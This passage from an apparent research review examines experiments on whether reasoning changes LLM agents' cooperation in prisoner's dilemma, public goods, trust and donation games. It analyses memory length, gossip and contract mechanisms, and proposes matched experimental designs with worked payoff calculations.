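It is also doubtful that the games were independent, because the agents kept memories from game to game, including notes on who had been evil and how those players had behaved. If the six games at each level were played as one series, as this suggests, a trick that worked early could influence all the later games. Each level would then be a single run, and the 0.9% would no longer apply. Agents at higher effort probably wrote their notes at higher effort too, so they may have played differently because their notes were better.

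The counts also aren't adjusted for how often evil players had the chance to let a mission succeed. They can do so only when they are on the mission, and 30% of the possible two-player teams in this game have no evil member. Ellawela doesn't report how many missions included an evil player at each effort level. The effort setting also apparently applied to every player, so the change could have started with good players who argued differently. Raising only the evil players' effort would test this.

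Ellawela compared less reasoning with more, since the "low" setting still allowed some. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, GPT-5.1 also accepts "none", which Ellawela didn't use. One strength of the design is that the mission prompt asks for the action before the written reason, so only native reasoning could affect the choice within a call.

### A matched design for one model

The following design uses the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In each run, 24 agents meet in random pairs for 20 rounds, which makes 480 decisions. All agents in a run share one condition. The prompt lists only the choices and payoffs from an agent's last five meetings, and the program deletes any reasoning or filler after each decision.

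| Condition | Native reasoning | Text before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A. Answer-only | Off | None |
| B. Filler | Off | Meaningless text of matched length |
| C. Prompted reasoning | Off | Steps the model writes on request |
| D. Native reasoning | On | The model's reasoning trace |

An open-weight model, which researchers can run on their own computers, is the easiest choice. Qwen3-8B, for example, lets them switch thinking on or off, read its traces, insert filler and use the same temperature in every condition, but it is much weaker than current commercial models. Among those, Claude Haiku 5.5 still lets researchers turn thinking off through the programming interface at high effort or below, although Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* notes that users of the Claude app can't. The effort level should then be the same in all four conditions. If the interface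 doesn't let the program insert filler into the model's reply, the model has to write the filler itself, which is a different treatment because the model then influences the filler's content.

The first step is a pilot of C and D to measure the length of their reasoning. If the typical lengths are 150 and 900 tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer, condition B needs a version of each length. The instruction in C should be as plain as possible, such as "Write out your reasoning before you choose", with no mention of payoffs, fairness or the other player. The other conditions get a neutral sentence of similar length in its place. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (2026) took a similar precaution in a prisoner's dilemma between two hospitals, using neutral padding as one of its prompt conditions and presenting the game in four layouts.

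Each pair of conditions answers a different question:

| Pair | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|
| A and B | Extra text without relevant content |
| A and C | Everything that comes with asking for reasoning |
| A and D | Everything that comes with switching native reasoning on |
| B (150 tokens) and C | The content of prompted reasoning, plus the instruction to reason |
| B (900 tokens) and D | The content of native reasoning, plus any habits specific to that mode |
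| C and D | Prompted against trained reasoning, including their different lengths |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cooperation rate is 80% in A, 74% with short filler, 72% with long filler, 50% in C and 46% in D. The total effect of prompted reasoning then splits into two parts:

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

30 = 6 + 24

Prompted reasoning lowers cooperation by 30 points. Irrelevant filler of the same length lowers it by 6, so the other 24 come from the reasoning and the request for it. Native reasoning lowers cooperation by 34 points, and filler of matching length accounts for 8 of them, leaving 26. With the effect of filler subtracted, native reasoning therefore lowers cooperation by only 2 points more than prompted reasoning does. Whether a difference of this size is more than noise depends on the number of runs.

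The split depends on which filler is used. In the tests by Baherwani and colleagues, lists of animals, fruits or colours made Qwen3.5-397B stop using the short answer format, and its accuracy on multiplication fell to almost zero. Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points. At least two kinds of filler are therefore necessary, and the pilot should rule out any that break the format before anyone looks at cooperation. If the remaining kinds give different cooperation rates, the sum above should be reported separately for each.

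Adding a harmony game to all four conditions makes the results easier to interpret because it shows whether answer-only agents understand the payoff table. For example, the payoffs could be swapped so that cooperating earns 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while defecting earns 2 and 0 against the same opponents.

After the first round, agents in different conditions no longer face the same situation, because a few early defections give everyone a worse history to respond to. To measure the effect of reasoning on a single decision, researchers can save several hundred histories from the answer-only runs and have agents in every condition make the next choice from each one. If the conditions differ by 5 points on these saved histories but by 30 points in complete runs, most of the 30-point difference came from agents reacting to one another.

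## Testing whether reasoning makes agents less cooperative

Several experiments on reasoning and cooperation use the public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to larger groups.

### The public goods game

Each of N players starts with an endowment e and decides how much of it to contribute to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by α and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. Player i, who contributes cᵢ, earns

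πᵢ = e − cᵢ + (α / N) · Σⱼ cⱼ

With four players, an endowment of 1 each and a pot that is doubled and split equally, each unit contributed pays 2/4 = 0.5 to every player. Players earn 2 each if all four contribute everything, and keep 1 each if nobody contributes. A lone free-rider keeps 1 and receives 0.5 from each of the three contributions, for a total of 2.5, while the contributors get 1.5 each. Contributing the full endowment therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 whatever the others do, but raises the group's total by 1. The game is a social dilemma whenever the multiplier α is larger than 1 and smaller than the number of players N.

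### GPT-4o with and without reasoning steps

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate. They concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect, an interpretation that researchers still dispute. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, by Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado, takes its title from the 2012 paper and tests whether language models show the same pattern.

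Li and Shirado used the four-player game with a doubled pot. Each player had 100 points and could contribute all of them or none. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 one-shot games without reasoning steps, and in 33% when it had to write 15 steps first. Five or six steps cut cooperation by about 60%, and longer chains made little further difference. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer cut cooperation by 58%.

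The weights were the same in every condition, so differences in training cannot explain the drop in cooperation. The prompts might explain part of it, because chain-of-thought replies had to follow a structured format and the other replies did not. Li and Shirado did not test meaningless filler or a neutral request for a second answer, so their experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from the content of the reasoning.

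### The same comparison in four model families

Li and Shirado then ran four pairs of models through six games, with 100 trials of each game per model. Three of the games measure cooperation. In one of these, the dictator game, a player divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has no say in the split.

| Without → with native reasoning | Dictator game: average points given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods game: cooperation |
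|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41 → 32 | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but some pairs are better evidence than others. Only the last row compares the same model with thinking on and off. In that row, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93 of 100 public goods games with thinking on, down from 99 with it off. DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without native reasoning, so R1 had little room to cooperate less.

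The prompts also always labelled cooperation "Option A" and listed it first. If reasoning weakens a habit of picking the first option, it would lower the measured cooperation rate without making the model more selfish. This can't fully explain the results, because models answer with a number in the dictator game, and giving fell there in all four pairs. But the option order could still have inflated the larger drops in the other two games.

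The remaining three games measure whether a player will give up points to punish unfair behaviour. In one, the player can give up 6 points to take 30 from someone who has robbed a third player. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials, and the reasoning model o1 did so in 59. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart in all three games. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished less in one game and more in the other two, so reasoning had no consistent effect on punishment.

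### What one selfish agent does to a group

Li and Shirado tested these tendencies in groups of four agents, using every mix of GPT-4o and o1 from all GPT-4o to all o1. They ran each of the five mixes 100 times, with ten rounds per run. The prompt described future interactions only as uncertain. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740.

These totals must leave out the endowments, since four players who keep everything for ten rounds already hold 4,000 points. They seem to count only the extra points that contributions create. Each contribution of 100 adds 100 to the group's total, so the maximum gain is 4,000, and the two figures correspond to cooperation rates of about 98% and 19%. With the endowments included, the groups would have finished with about 7,900 and 4,700 points, which is still a large gap but smaller than the fivefold ratio suggests.

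In mixed groups, the two models influenced each other. With two agents of each kind, GPT-4o began at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 somewhat more, until the group settled below 50%. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but groups with more o1 agents earned less. Comparing agents' earnings only within mixed groups would therefore favor o1, even though it does the most damage to the group.

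### Free-riding when agents can punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between an institution with sanctions and one without, then contributed up to 20 tokens to its institution's pot. The program multiplied each pot by 1.6 and shared it among that institution's members. Members of the sanctioning institution could also spend up to 20 further tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3.

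If all seven agents join the same institution, a contributed token returns 1.6/7 = 0.23 to the agent who gave it, compared with 0.5 in Li and Shirado's game. An agent therefore loses more per contributed token here, unless other agents reward it or punish those who hold back. An agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if nobody contributes.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Average payoff per round | Decisions to give 5 or less |
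|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 46.83 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 41.40 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 45.71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.07 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.57 | 36.95 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 41.47 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 43.71 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.24 | 43.49 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 39.83 | 69% |

The paper's main finding is that every reasoning model contributed less than every model without native reasoning. People in the experiment that inspired the design contributed 18.3. However, all agents had to justify their decisions in words, so the models without native reasoning may also have deliberated.

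Only the o3-mini rows vary reasoning within one model, and they complicate the finding that reasoning makes agents less cooperative. Contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.28 to 11.07 to 12.57. If more deliberation led to more free-riding, they should have fallen. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, so the second increase could be chance. The study also had no o3-mini condition without reasoning, so it does not show how going from no reasoning to some affects contributions.

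o3-mini contributed more at higher effort but earned less. Before sanctions, the average payoff is 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution, which gives 45.6, 46.6 and 47.5 tokens at low, medium and high effort. The actual payoffs were lower by 1.9, 5.2 and 10.6. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each punishment token destroys four, the one spent and the three taken away. The gaps therefore imply that the groups lost more to punishment as effort rose, even though contributions alone would suggest that high effort was good for the group.

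Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025 that developers have since replaced, so the reported cooperation rates are out of date. Later work has tested whether the pattern persists.

### Newer models with thinking on and off

Affonso's April 2026 study of 25 models tested two of them with thinking off and on. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of decisions without thinking and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2 percentage points less with thinking on. If the trials were independent, the 95% intervals rule out drops of more than about 5 points for Claude and 6 for Gemini. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated in 36.6% of decisions and DeepSeek-V3 in 31.0%, while Li and Shirado found the opposite order for models with the same names.

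Deliberation may still have an effect despite these small differences, because models without a thinking phase could still reason in their visible replies. The dataset contains 545,691 visible explanations of at least 30 characters for 826,990 decisions, so in many rounds the comparison was probably between visible reasoning alone and visible reasoning plus a thinking phase. The drop from 96% to 33% in GPT-4o instead came from comparing very little written reasoning with a lot.

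Differences between models were far larger, and Affonso concludes that the provider explains more of this variation than model size, reasoning capability or generation. Anthropic's four largest models were all between 69.0% and 71.5%. OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

The evidence for the provider's role is weaker than the conclusion suggests, for three reasons:

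- Provider accounts for about 40% of the variance in the 25 published rates. Sorting the same models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Affonso gives only averages and ranges for providers, and no formal test.
- The models did not all face the same opponents. The nine frontier models met only scripted players, while the others also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6's opponent had just cooperated in 72% of the rounds after the first, and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 50%. Both models mostly returned what they received, so part of the gap between them may come from their opponents.
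- Only three models count as thinking models in the study. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash count as non-thinking, although all three reason by default and Affonso doesn't mention switching this off. The study therefore can't say much about how reasoning capability compares with provider.

If those defaults did apply, the models that reasoned before acting ranged from GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated, to Gemini 3 Flash, which cooperated in most of its decisions.

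### How reasoning models respond to a partner

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, published by Celso de Melo and colleagues in October 2026, separates results for very different partners that an overall cooperation rate would average together. Each model played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner that was either generous or extortionate. The generous partner always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection. The extortionate partner cooperated just often enough to keep the model cooperating, and exploited it the rest of the time. The researchers also told the model whether the partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation, and showed it the partner's facial expression after each round.

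Overall, the newer reasoning models were no less cooperative than the older non-reasoning ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, while the older models ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reasoning models' cooperation depended heavily on how the partner behaved, at 91% with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Reputation mattered less, with 62% cooperation when the partner was reputed to be cooperative and 42% when reputed to be competitive. Facial expressions had no overall effect.

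The two groups of models differ in generation, as de Melo and colleagues acknowledge. They also differ in procedure, because the newer reasoning models had to explain every decision, while the older models did not have to in their main runs. Even with thinking effort set to its minimum, the newer models cooperated almost every time in the harmony game, where cooperating is always best, while the older models cooperated only about 60% of the time. The newer models' better grasp of the game apparently did not require long deliberation, which suggests that training accounts for part of the difference between the groups.

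The reasoning models behaved differently from each other in the last round. With a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 runs and GPT-5.2 in none of 90. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 26 of 30 runs when reputation was good and 9 of 30 when reputation was bad.

### When gossip makes cooperation pay

In the experiments so far, agents who cooperated could at best hope that the same partners would return the favour. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes that possibility by using a donation game in which no pair meets twice. A donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, but any help in return must come from somebody else. This is indirect reciprocity, and for it to work, agents need some way to learn how others have behaved.

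In one condition, the recipient posts a public message about the donor after each meeting. Suppose everyone helps only those whom no message has accused of refusing. Agents alternate between donor and recipient, so an agent who keeps helping pays c now, receives b next round, pays c again, and so on. If a payoff one round later is worth a fraction γ of its present value, this stream is worth

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

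An agent who refuses now and never gets or gives help again earns 0, so helping is worthwhile if γ is at least c/b. When the benefit is three times the cost, agents need to value the next round at least a third as much as the present one; the experiments used γ = 0.99. Without gossip, or with a known last round, a self-interested agent should never help. Universal refusal also remains an equilibrium with gossip, so cooperation is possible in theory but not guaranteed.

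Zhu and colleagues told all agents to pursue their own long-term interest. In the game with no set end, the four models they classed as reasoning models never helped without gossip, but helped in 69% to 100% of decisions with it. When the game had a known last round, these models mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some chat models still helped.

DeepSeek-V3.1 provides the clearest comparison because it ran with thinking both off and on. Without gossip, it never helped in either mode. With gossip, it helped in 94% of decisions with thinking off and in all of them with thinking on. Changing the incentive by adding gossip mattered far more than turning on native reasoning. But every agent had a reflection step in which it considered how to pursue its goal, so even the thinking-off runs included some reasoning.

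The chat and reasoning groups are less distinct than one would expect from their labels. With gossip, chat models helped in 87% of decisions on average and reasoning models in 85%. The reasoning group also includes Kimi-K2-Instruct, which its developer released without a long thinking mode.

### Three explanations

These results seem contradictory if reasoning always affects cooperation in the same way. Researchers have proposed three explanations, each of which fits some of the evidence.

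Human writing often praises cooperation, and developers train models to be considerate, so a model that answers immediately may cooperate out of habit. If it works through the payoffs first, it finds that keeping its points earns it more whatever the others do. This explains why GPT-4o's cooperation collapsed although its weights stayed the same, and why five or six reasoning steps were enough, since the calculation is short.

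Some models still cooperate when they reason, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning makes agents less cooperative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 93% of public goods games with thinking on. The flat results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the rising contributions of o3-mini are weaker evidence, because neither comparison included a condition where the model answered without reasoning. Even the condition with less reasoning may have included most of the deliberation that affects cooperation.

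**The provider's training decides whether a model cooperates.** Two models can calculate the same payoffs and still act differently, because training has also shaped how they act on those calculations. The best evidence comes from the last round in the study by de Melo and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had the same instructions, payoffs and scripted partners, and both could reason at length, yet one always cooperated with generous partners and the other never did. Training would also explain why DeepSeek-V3 cooperated little without native reasoning, and why recent models tested on CoopEval, a cooperation benchmark, defect in one-shot games with or without reasoning.

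Training alone can't explain why GPT-4o changed so much between prompts, or why DeepSeek-V3.1 went from never helping to almost always helping once agents could gossip. Provider is also too broad a category, since OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% in Affonso's study. Each model's particular training is a better candidate explanation.

It is also unclear which stage of training produces the cooperation. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, cite an analysis of Llama-3-8B that found a stronger cooperative tendency before instruction tuning than after it. In that model, training on human text seems to have created the tendency and later training seems to have weakened it, but the analysis covers only one pair of models in one game.

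**Reasoning follows the incentives in the prompt.** On this view, better reasoning makes a model more selfish only when the stated payoffs reward selfishness. Downes and colleagues use this view to explain why Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observed free-riding while the gossip experiment produced cooperation. It also fits the reasoning models' perfect record in the harmony game and their very different treatment of generous and extortionate partners. It might even explain why o3-mini's contributions rose, since the threat of punishment can make contributing the safer choice.

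Downes and colleagues also say what would count against the idea: reasoning that shifts behaviour against the stated incentives. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperation in the last round may be such a result, since defecting on a cooperating partner earned 7 points, cooperating earned 5, and the partner had no later round in which to retaliate. But the prediction is about the change that reasoning causes, and nobody ran that model in the same game with thinking off. If it cooperates just as often without thinking, reasoning only left an existing tendency unchanged.

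A pilot experiment by Downes and colleagues, which did not vary reasoning, gives another reason for doubt. It shows that when a prompt contains both a story and a payoff rule, an agent may follow the story. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents drew on what the prompt described as a shared supply, and in one condition each agent had to take at least 13.75 units per period on average to stay solvent. The agents took 13.4 on average, and 13 of 60 went bankrupt. The story suggested restraint, but taking more would have harmed nobody because the program always granted requests in full.

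### An experiment that would separate them

The explanations make different predictions if the experimenter varies the goal as well as the reasoning. Suppose agents play a one-shot public goods game in a true answer-only setup and with native reasoning. In each setup, their goal is left unspecified, set to maximising their own points, or set to maximising the group's total. The table shows how turning on reasoning should change cooperation under each explanation.

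| Goal in the prompt | Deliberation exposes the selfish optimum | Training decides | Reasoning follows stated incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Falls in every model | Differs between models | Falls, since only the payoffs guide the choice |
| Own points | Falls | Differs between models | Falls |
| Group's total | Falls or stays the same | Differs between models | Rises |

The group goal separates the first explanation from the third. Testing the role of training requires several models from each of several providers. If responses differ between providers but are similar among models from the same provider, that supports Affonso's conclusion. If models from the same provider also differ, the cause is more specific than which company trained them.

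The models should have moderate cooperation rates in the answer-only setup. GPT-4o's rate of 96% could hardly rise under the group goal, and DeepSeek-V3's rate of 3% in the prisoner's dilemma could hardly fall. The order and labels of the options should vary at random, so that a preference for "Option A" isn't mistaken for generosity.

The test also needs a larger sample than most of these studies used. With cooperation near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point change, the size of the drop in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, requires about 1,100 independent decisions per condition. In one-shot games, each decision can count as independent if every call starts afresh. Repeated games need that many runs, or a sample size calculated from how much results vary between runs.

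## Testing whether cooperation lasts: memory, rules of the game and selection

Agents that cooperate in the first round of a game may have stopped by the fiftieth. Whether they keep cooperating depends on how much of the game's history they see, how the rules let them respond to a defector, and which strategies spread through the population.

### Why repetition can make cooperation pay

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and after each round there is a probability δ that another round follows. One of them plays "grim trigger", which means cooperating until somebody defects and defecting ever after. If the other player always cooperates, it can expect to earn

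2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

If it defects now, it gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains 1 point in the current round and loses 1 point in each later round, so it is better only if the player expects fewer than one later round on average. In the earlier notation, the condition for cooperating is δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in *SODE* also give 1/2.

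This condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because constant mutual defection remains an equilibrium however likely the next round is. If players know which round is last, they have no incentive to cooperate. Self-interested players defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterward. Their choice in the round before therefore can't change what happens in the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Experimenters who want cooperation to be possible therefore tell agents the probability that the game continues after each round instead of the number of rounds.

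Players also need to remember defections in order to punish them, but a short memory is enough. If δ is 0.8 and a partner defects whenever the last three rounds contain a defection, then a player who defects gains 1 point now but loses at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points later.

### Longer histories, less cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a longer history often harms cooperation, even though an agent can always ignore the older rounds. They had two or three agents on the same model play together for up to 500 rounds. They told each agent that there was a 99% chance of another round, and asked it to maximise its long-run total and reason briefly before acting. At 99%, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is worth 200 points and defecting only 102, so the agents had a strong incentive to cooperate.

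The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from 0 to 80. They tested seven open-weight models in four games, with three runs per setting. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, they used two less familiar games:

- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, 2 points also pass from the higher claimant to the lower one. Undercutting the other player by 1 always pays, but if both keep doing so they end up with 2 each instead of 5.
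- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest in the other, who decides whether to share the returns.

The table shows five of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Cooperation rate by number of visible rounds | 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 36% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 93% | 99% | 15% | 7% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods | 4% | 83% | 71% | 65% | 46% |
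| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15% | 38% | 40% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Agents usually cooperated more when they could see two past rounds instead of none, as the theory predicts. Showing them more than two rounds lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations. Liu and colleagues call these 18 "memory cursed", but their definition covers every combination that failed to stay at 95% or above, so the label is a poor guide to the size of the drop. Between 2 and 80 visible rounds, the drops ranged from 3 points (the Mistral row) to 85 (the GPT-OSS-120B row).

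The decline can also be abrupt. GPT-OSS-20B still cooperated in 85% of its prisoner's dilemma decisions when it could see three past rounds, but in 36% when it could see five. Two experiments whose memory windows differ by only two rounds may therefore give very different cooperation rates.

Three runs are a small sample for games in which play can settle into one pattern and stay there. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% in the traveler's dilemma with 40 visible rounds, with a standard deviation of 47 points. One run near 100% and two near 0% would produce these figures, and in that case the average would not be close to the result of any run.

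### What in the history does the damage

A longer history makes the prompt longer and adds more past defections. To separate these two effects, Liu and colleagues tested five models in the trust game, keeping 80 rounds in the prompt but replacing most of them with invented records of mutual cooperation.

| Cooperation rate in the trust game | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | Only 2 real rounds |
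|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 97% | 51% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2% | 88% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 84% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 45% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 36% | 29% |

Prompt length alone can't explain the collapse, since cooperation recovered in prompts of the same length. But besides removing bad memories, the invented records presumably gave agents a strong reason to trust their partners by showing 78 rounds of good behaviour. All five models cooperated more with these records than with a two-round history. An agent that simply reciprocates would do the same, so the result doesn't show that long histories make agents irrational.

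In combinations where cooperation lasted, the reasoning traces contained more forward-looking words, such as "future" and "long-term", relative to words about risk and past patterns. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Mistral-7B on forward-looking traces from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

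The model wasn't fine-tuned on the last three games, and the cooperative action has a different label in the traveler's dilemma, so it can't have just memorised which label to choose. It may still have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. The researchers selected traces by style, not final action, but 98% of the traces in that style ended in cooperation. Fine-tuning a second copy on cooperative traces without forward-looking arguments would help show which it learned.

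The researchers also removed chain of thought by telling agents to output only their action. They highlight the game where this affected each model most. For Llama-3.3-70B, that was the trust game, where it cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 7% with it. Across all 28 combinations with 80 visible rounds, cooperation was higher without chain of thought in 17, the same in 7 and lower in 4. In one of those 4, Gemma-3-12B never contributed to the public good without chain of thought but contributed in 53% of decisions with it.

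Separating out the two GPT-OSS models makes the averages clearer. OpenAI trained these models to reason natively, so changing the prompt may not have stopped them from deliberating.

| Average cooperation over four games | 2 visible rounds | 80 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five models without native reasoning, chain of thought | 80% | 62% |
| The same models, action only | 76% | 75% |
| Two GPT-OSS models, chain of thought | 71% | 19% |
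| The same models, action only | 74% | 25% |

In the five models without native reasoning, the decline in cooperation almost disappeared when they stopped writing out their reasoning. This is partly because one unstable combination rose from 1% to 67%; the rest still fell by about 4 points. The GPT-OSS models declined about as much under either prompt, as would be expected if they reasoned under both. This supports the idea that deliberation leads models to treat a record of defections as a reason to defect, but the idea still needs to be tested in a model whose reasoning can be switched on and off.

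The action-only results for three visible rounds look like a mistake. Gemma-3-12B's contribution rate in the public goods game was 0% with two rounds, 79% with three and 0% with five. Llama-3.3-70B's rate in the trust game fell from 100% to 61% at three rounds and then returned to 100%. Both three-round values resemble the chain-of-thought results for the same history length, so those runs may have used the wrong prompt. The comparison between 2 and 80 rounds doesn't depend on those results.

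Finally, Liu and colleagues paired agents that saw 2 rounds of history with agents that saw 80. In the trust game, the long-memory agents cooperated 10 to 28 points less than their partners. Their role may explain part of this gap, because they played as Player 2, the only player who gains by defecting on a cooperator in this game. Results were more mixed in the public goods game, where all players have the same role. When one short-memory agent played with two long-memory agents, it contributed 33 points more than they did when the model was GPT-OSS-20B, but only 1 point more when it was Llama-4-Scout.

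### Telling generous partners from exploiters

Lasting cooperation also requires agents to treat good and bad partners differently. Jung and colleagues tested this by having five small open models play 30-round games against scripted partners, some generous and others extortionate, like those in the study by de Melo and colleagues. Their main measure was the cooperation rate with generous partners minus the rate with extortionate ones.

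The three reasoning models averaged a difference of 29 points but varied widely. Qwen3-8B reached 53 points, a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 reached 33, and Olmo-3-7B-Think reached only 2. The two instruction-tuned models averaged −3. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, was 28 points more likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. An overall cooperation rate would make this model look friendly when it is just easy to exploit.

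Reputation had a similar effect. In single-round games, agents saw a stranger's public score, which ranged from −5 to +5. Reasoning models cooperated with high-scoring strangers 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones, compared with 37 points for instruction-tuned models. Telling agents that future opponents would see their choice raised cooperation by 12 percentage points in reasoning models and 4 in instruction-tuned models. When agents saw no score, reasoning models cooperated in 60% of games and instruction-tuned models in 20%. This is the opposite of the pattern in most of the one-shot comparisons described earlier.

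Jung and colleagues had groups of five agents play ten-round matches against each other without knowing who their partners were. In some groups, two of the agents had a persona with instructions to keep cooperating and not retaliate. The other three cooperated more in these groups if they ran on reasoning models, but less if they ran on instruction-tuned ones, which took advantage of the committed cooperators.

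In some traces, Qwen3-8B correctly calculated the payoffs for the current round but left out every later round, which may explain why reasoning models defected in a repeated game. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p in this round and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. Jung and colleagues therefore added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total score.

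With the reminder, Qwen3-8B's difference between generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 points, while Llama-3.1-8B didn't improve. The published group comparison shows a larger increase, from 29 to 80, because it compares the average of three reasoning models without the reminder to one model with it.

A reminder may not be enough to keep agents cooperating after many defections. The agents in the study by Liu and colleagues were also told the exact chance of another round and instructed to maximise their long-run total, but many still stopped cooperating when they could see a long record of defections.

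### Four ways to change the rules

A designer can change the game, rather than how agents think, so that cooperation is in the agents' interest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms for doing this in the four games that Liu and colleagues used. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own points, and the models played each other in every combination.

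Without a mechanism, almost all of these models defected in one-shot games. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in three of the games. The agents were told to pursue their own points, so this baseline shows that they understood the incentives, but it is little evidence of how generous they would be without that instruction.

**Repetition** keeps the same players together, with an 80% chance of another round and the last three rounds visible. The condition from the start of this section requires this chance to be at least 50% in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 25% in the traveler's dilemma, and 62.5% for the tempted player in the trust game. An 80% chance is therefore enough in all four games.

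Under **Reputation**, each agent meets new partners every round and sees their past behaviour. In one version, agents see only what happened in their partner's own games. In the other, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, which should help them tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment.

**Mediation** lets players delegate their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. For the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1 if the other player delegates, and both earn the same if the other player acts alone. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and nobody who delegates can be exploited.

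**Contracts** attach payments to actions. Suppose the players agree that anyone who cooperates collects 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each earns 2. If only one cooperates, the cooperator ends with 0 + 2 = 2 and the defector with 3 − 2 = 1. If both defect, each earns 1. So a player now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

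For mediation and contracts, each agent proposes a plan and the agents vote. The winning plan applies if they delegate to it or accept it. The table gives the average payoff under each mechanism as a share of the possible gain, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
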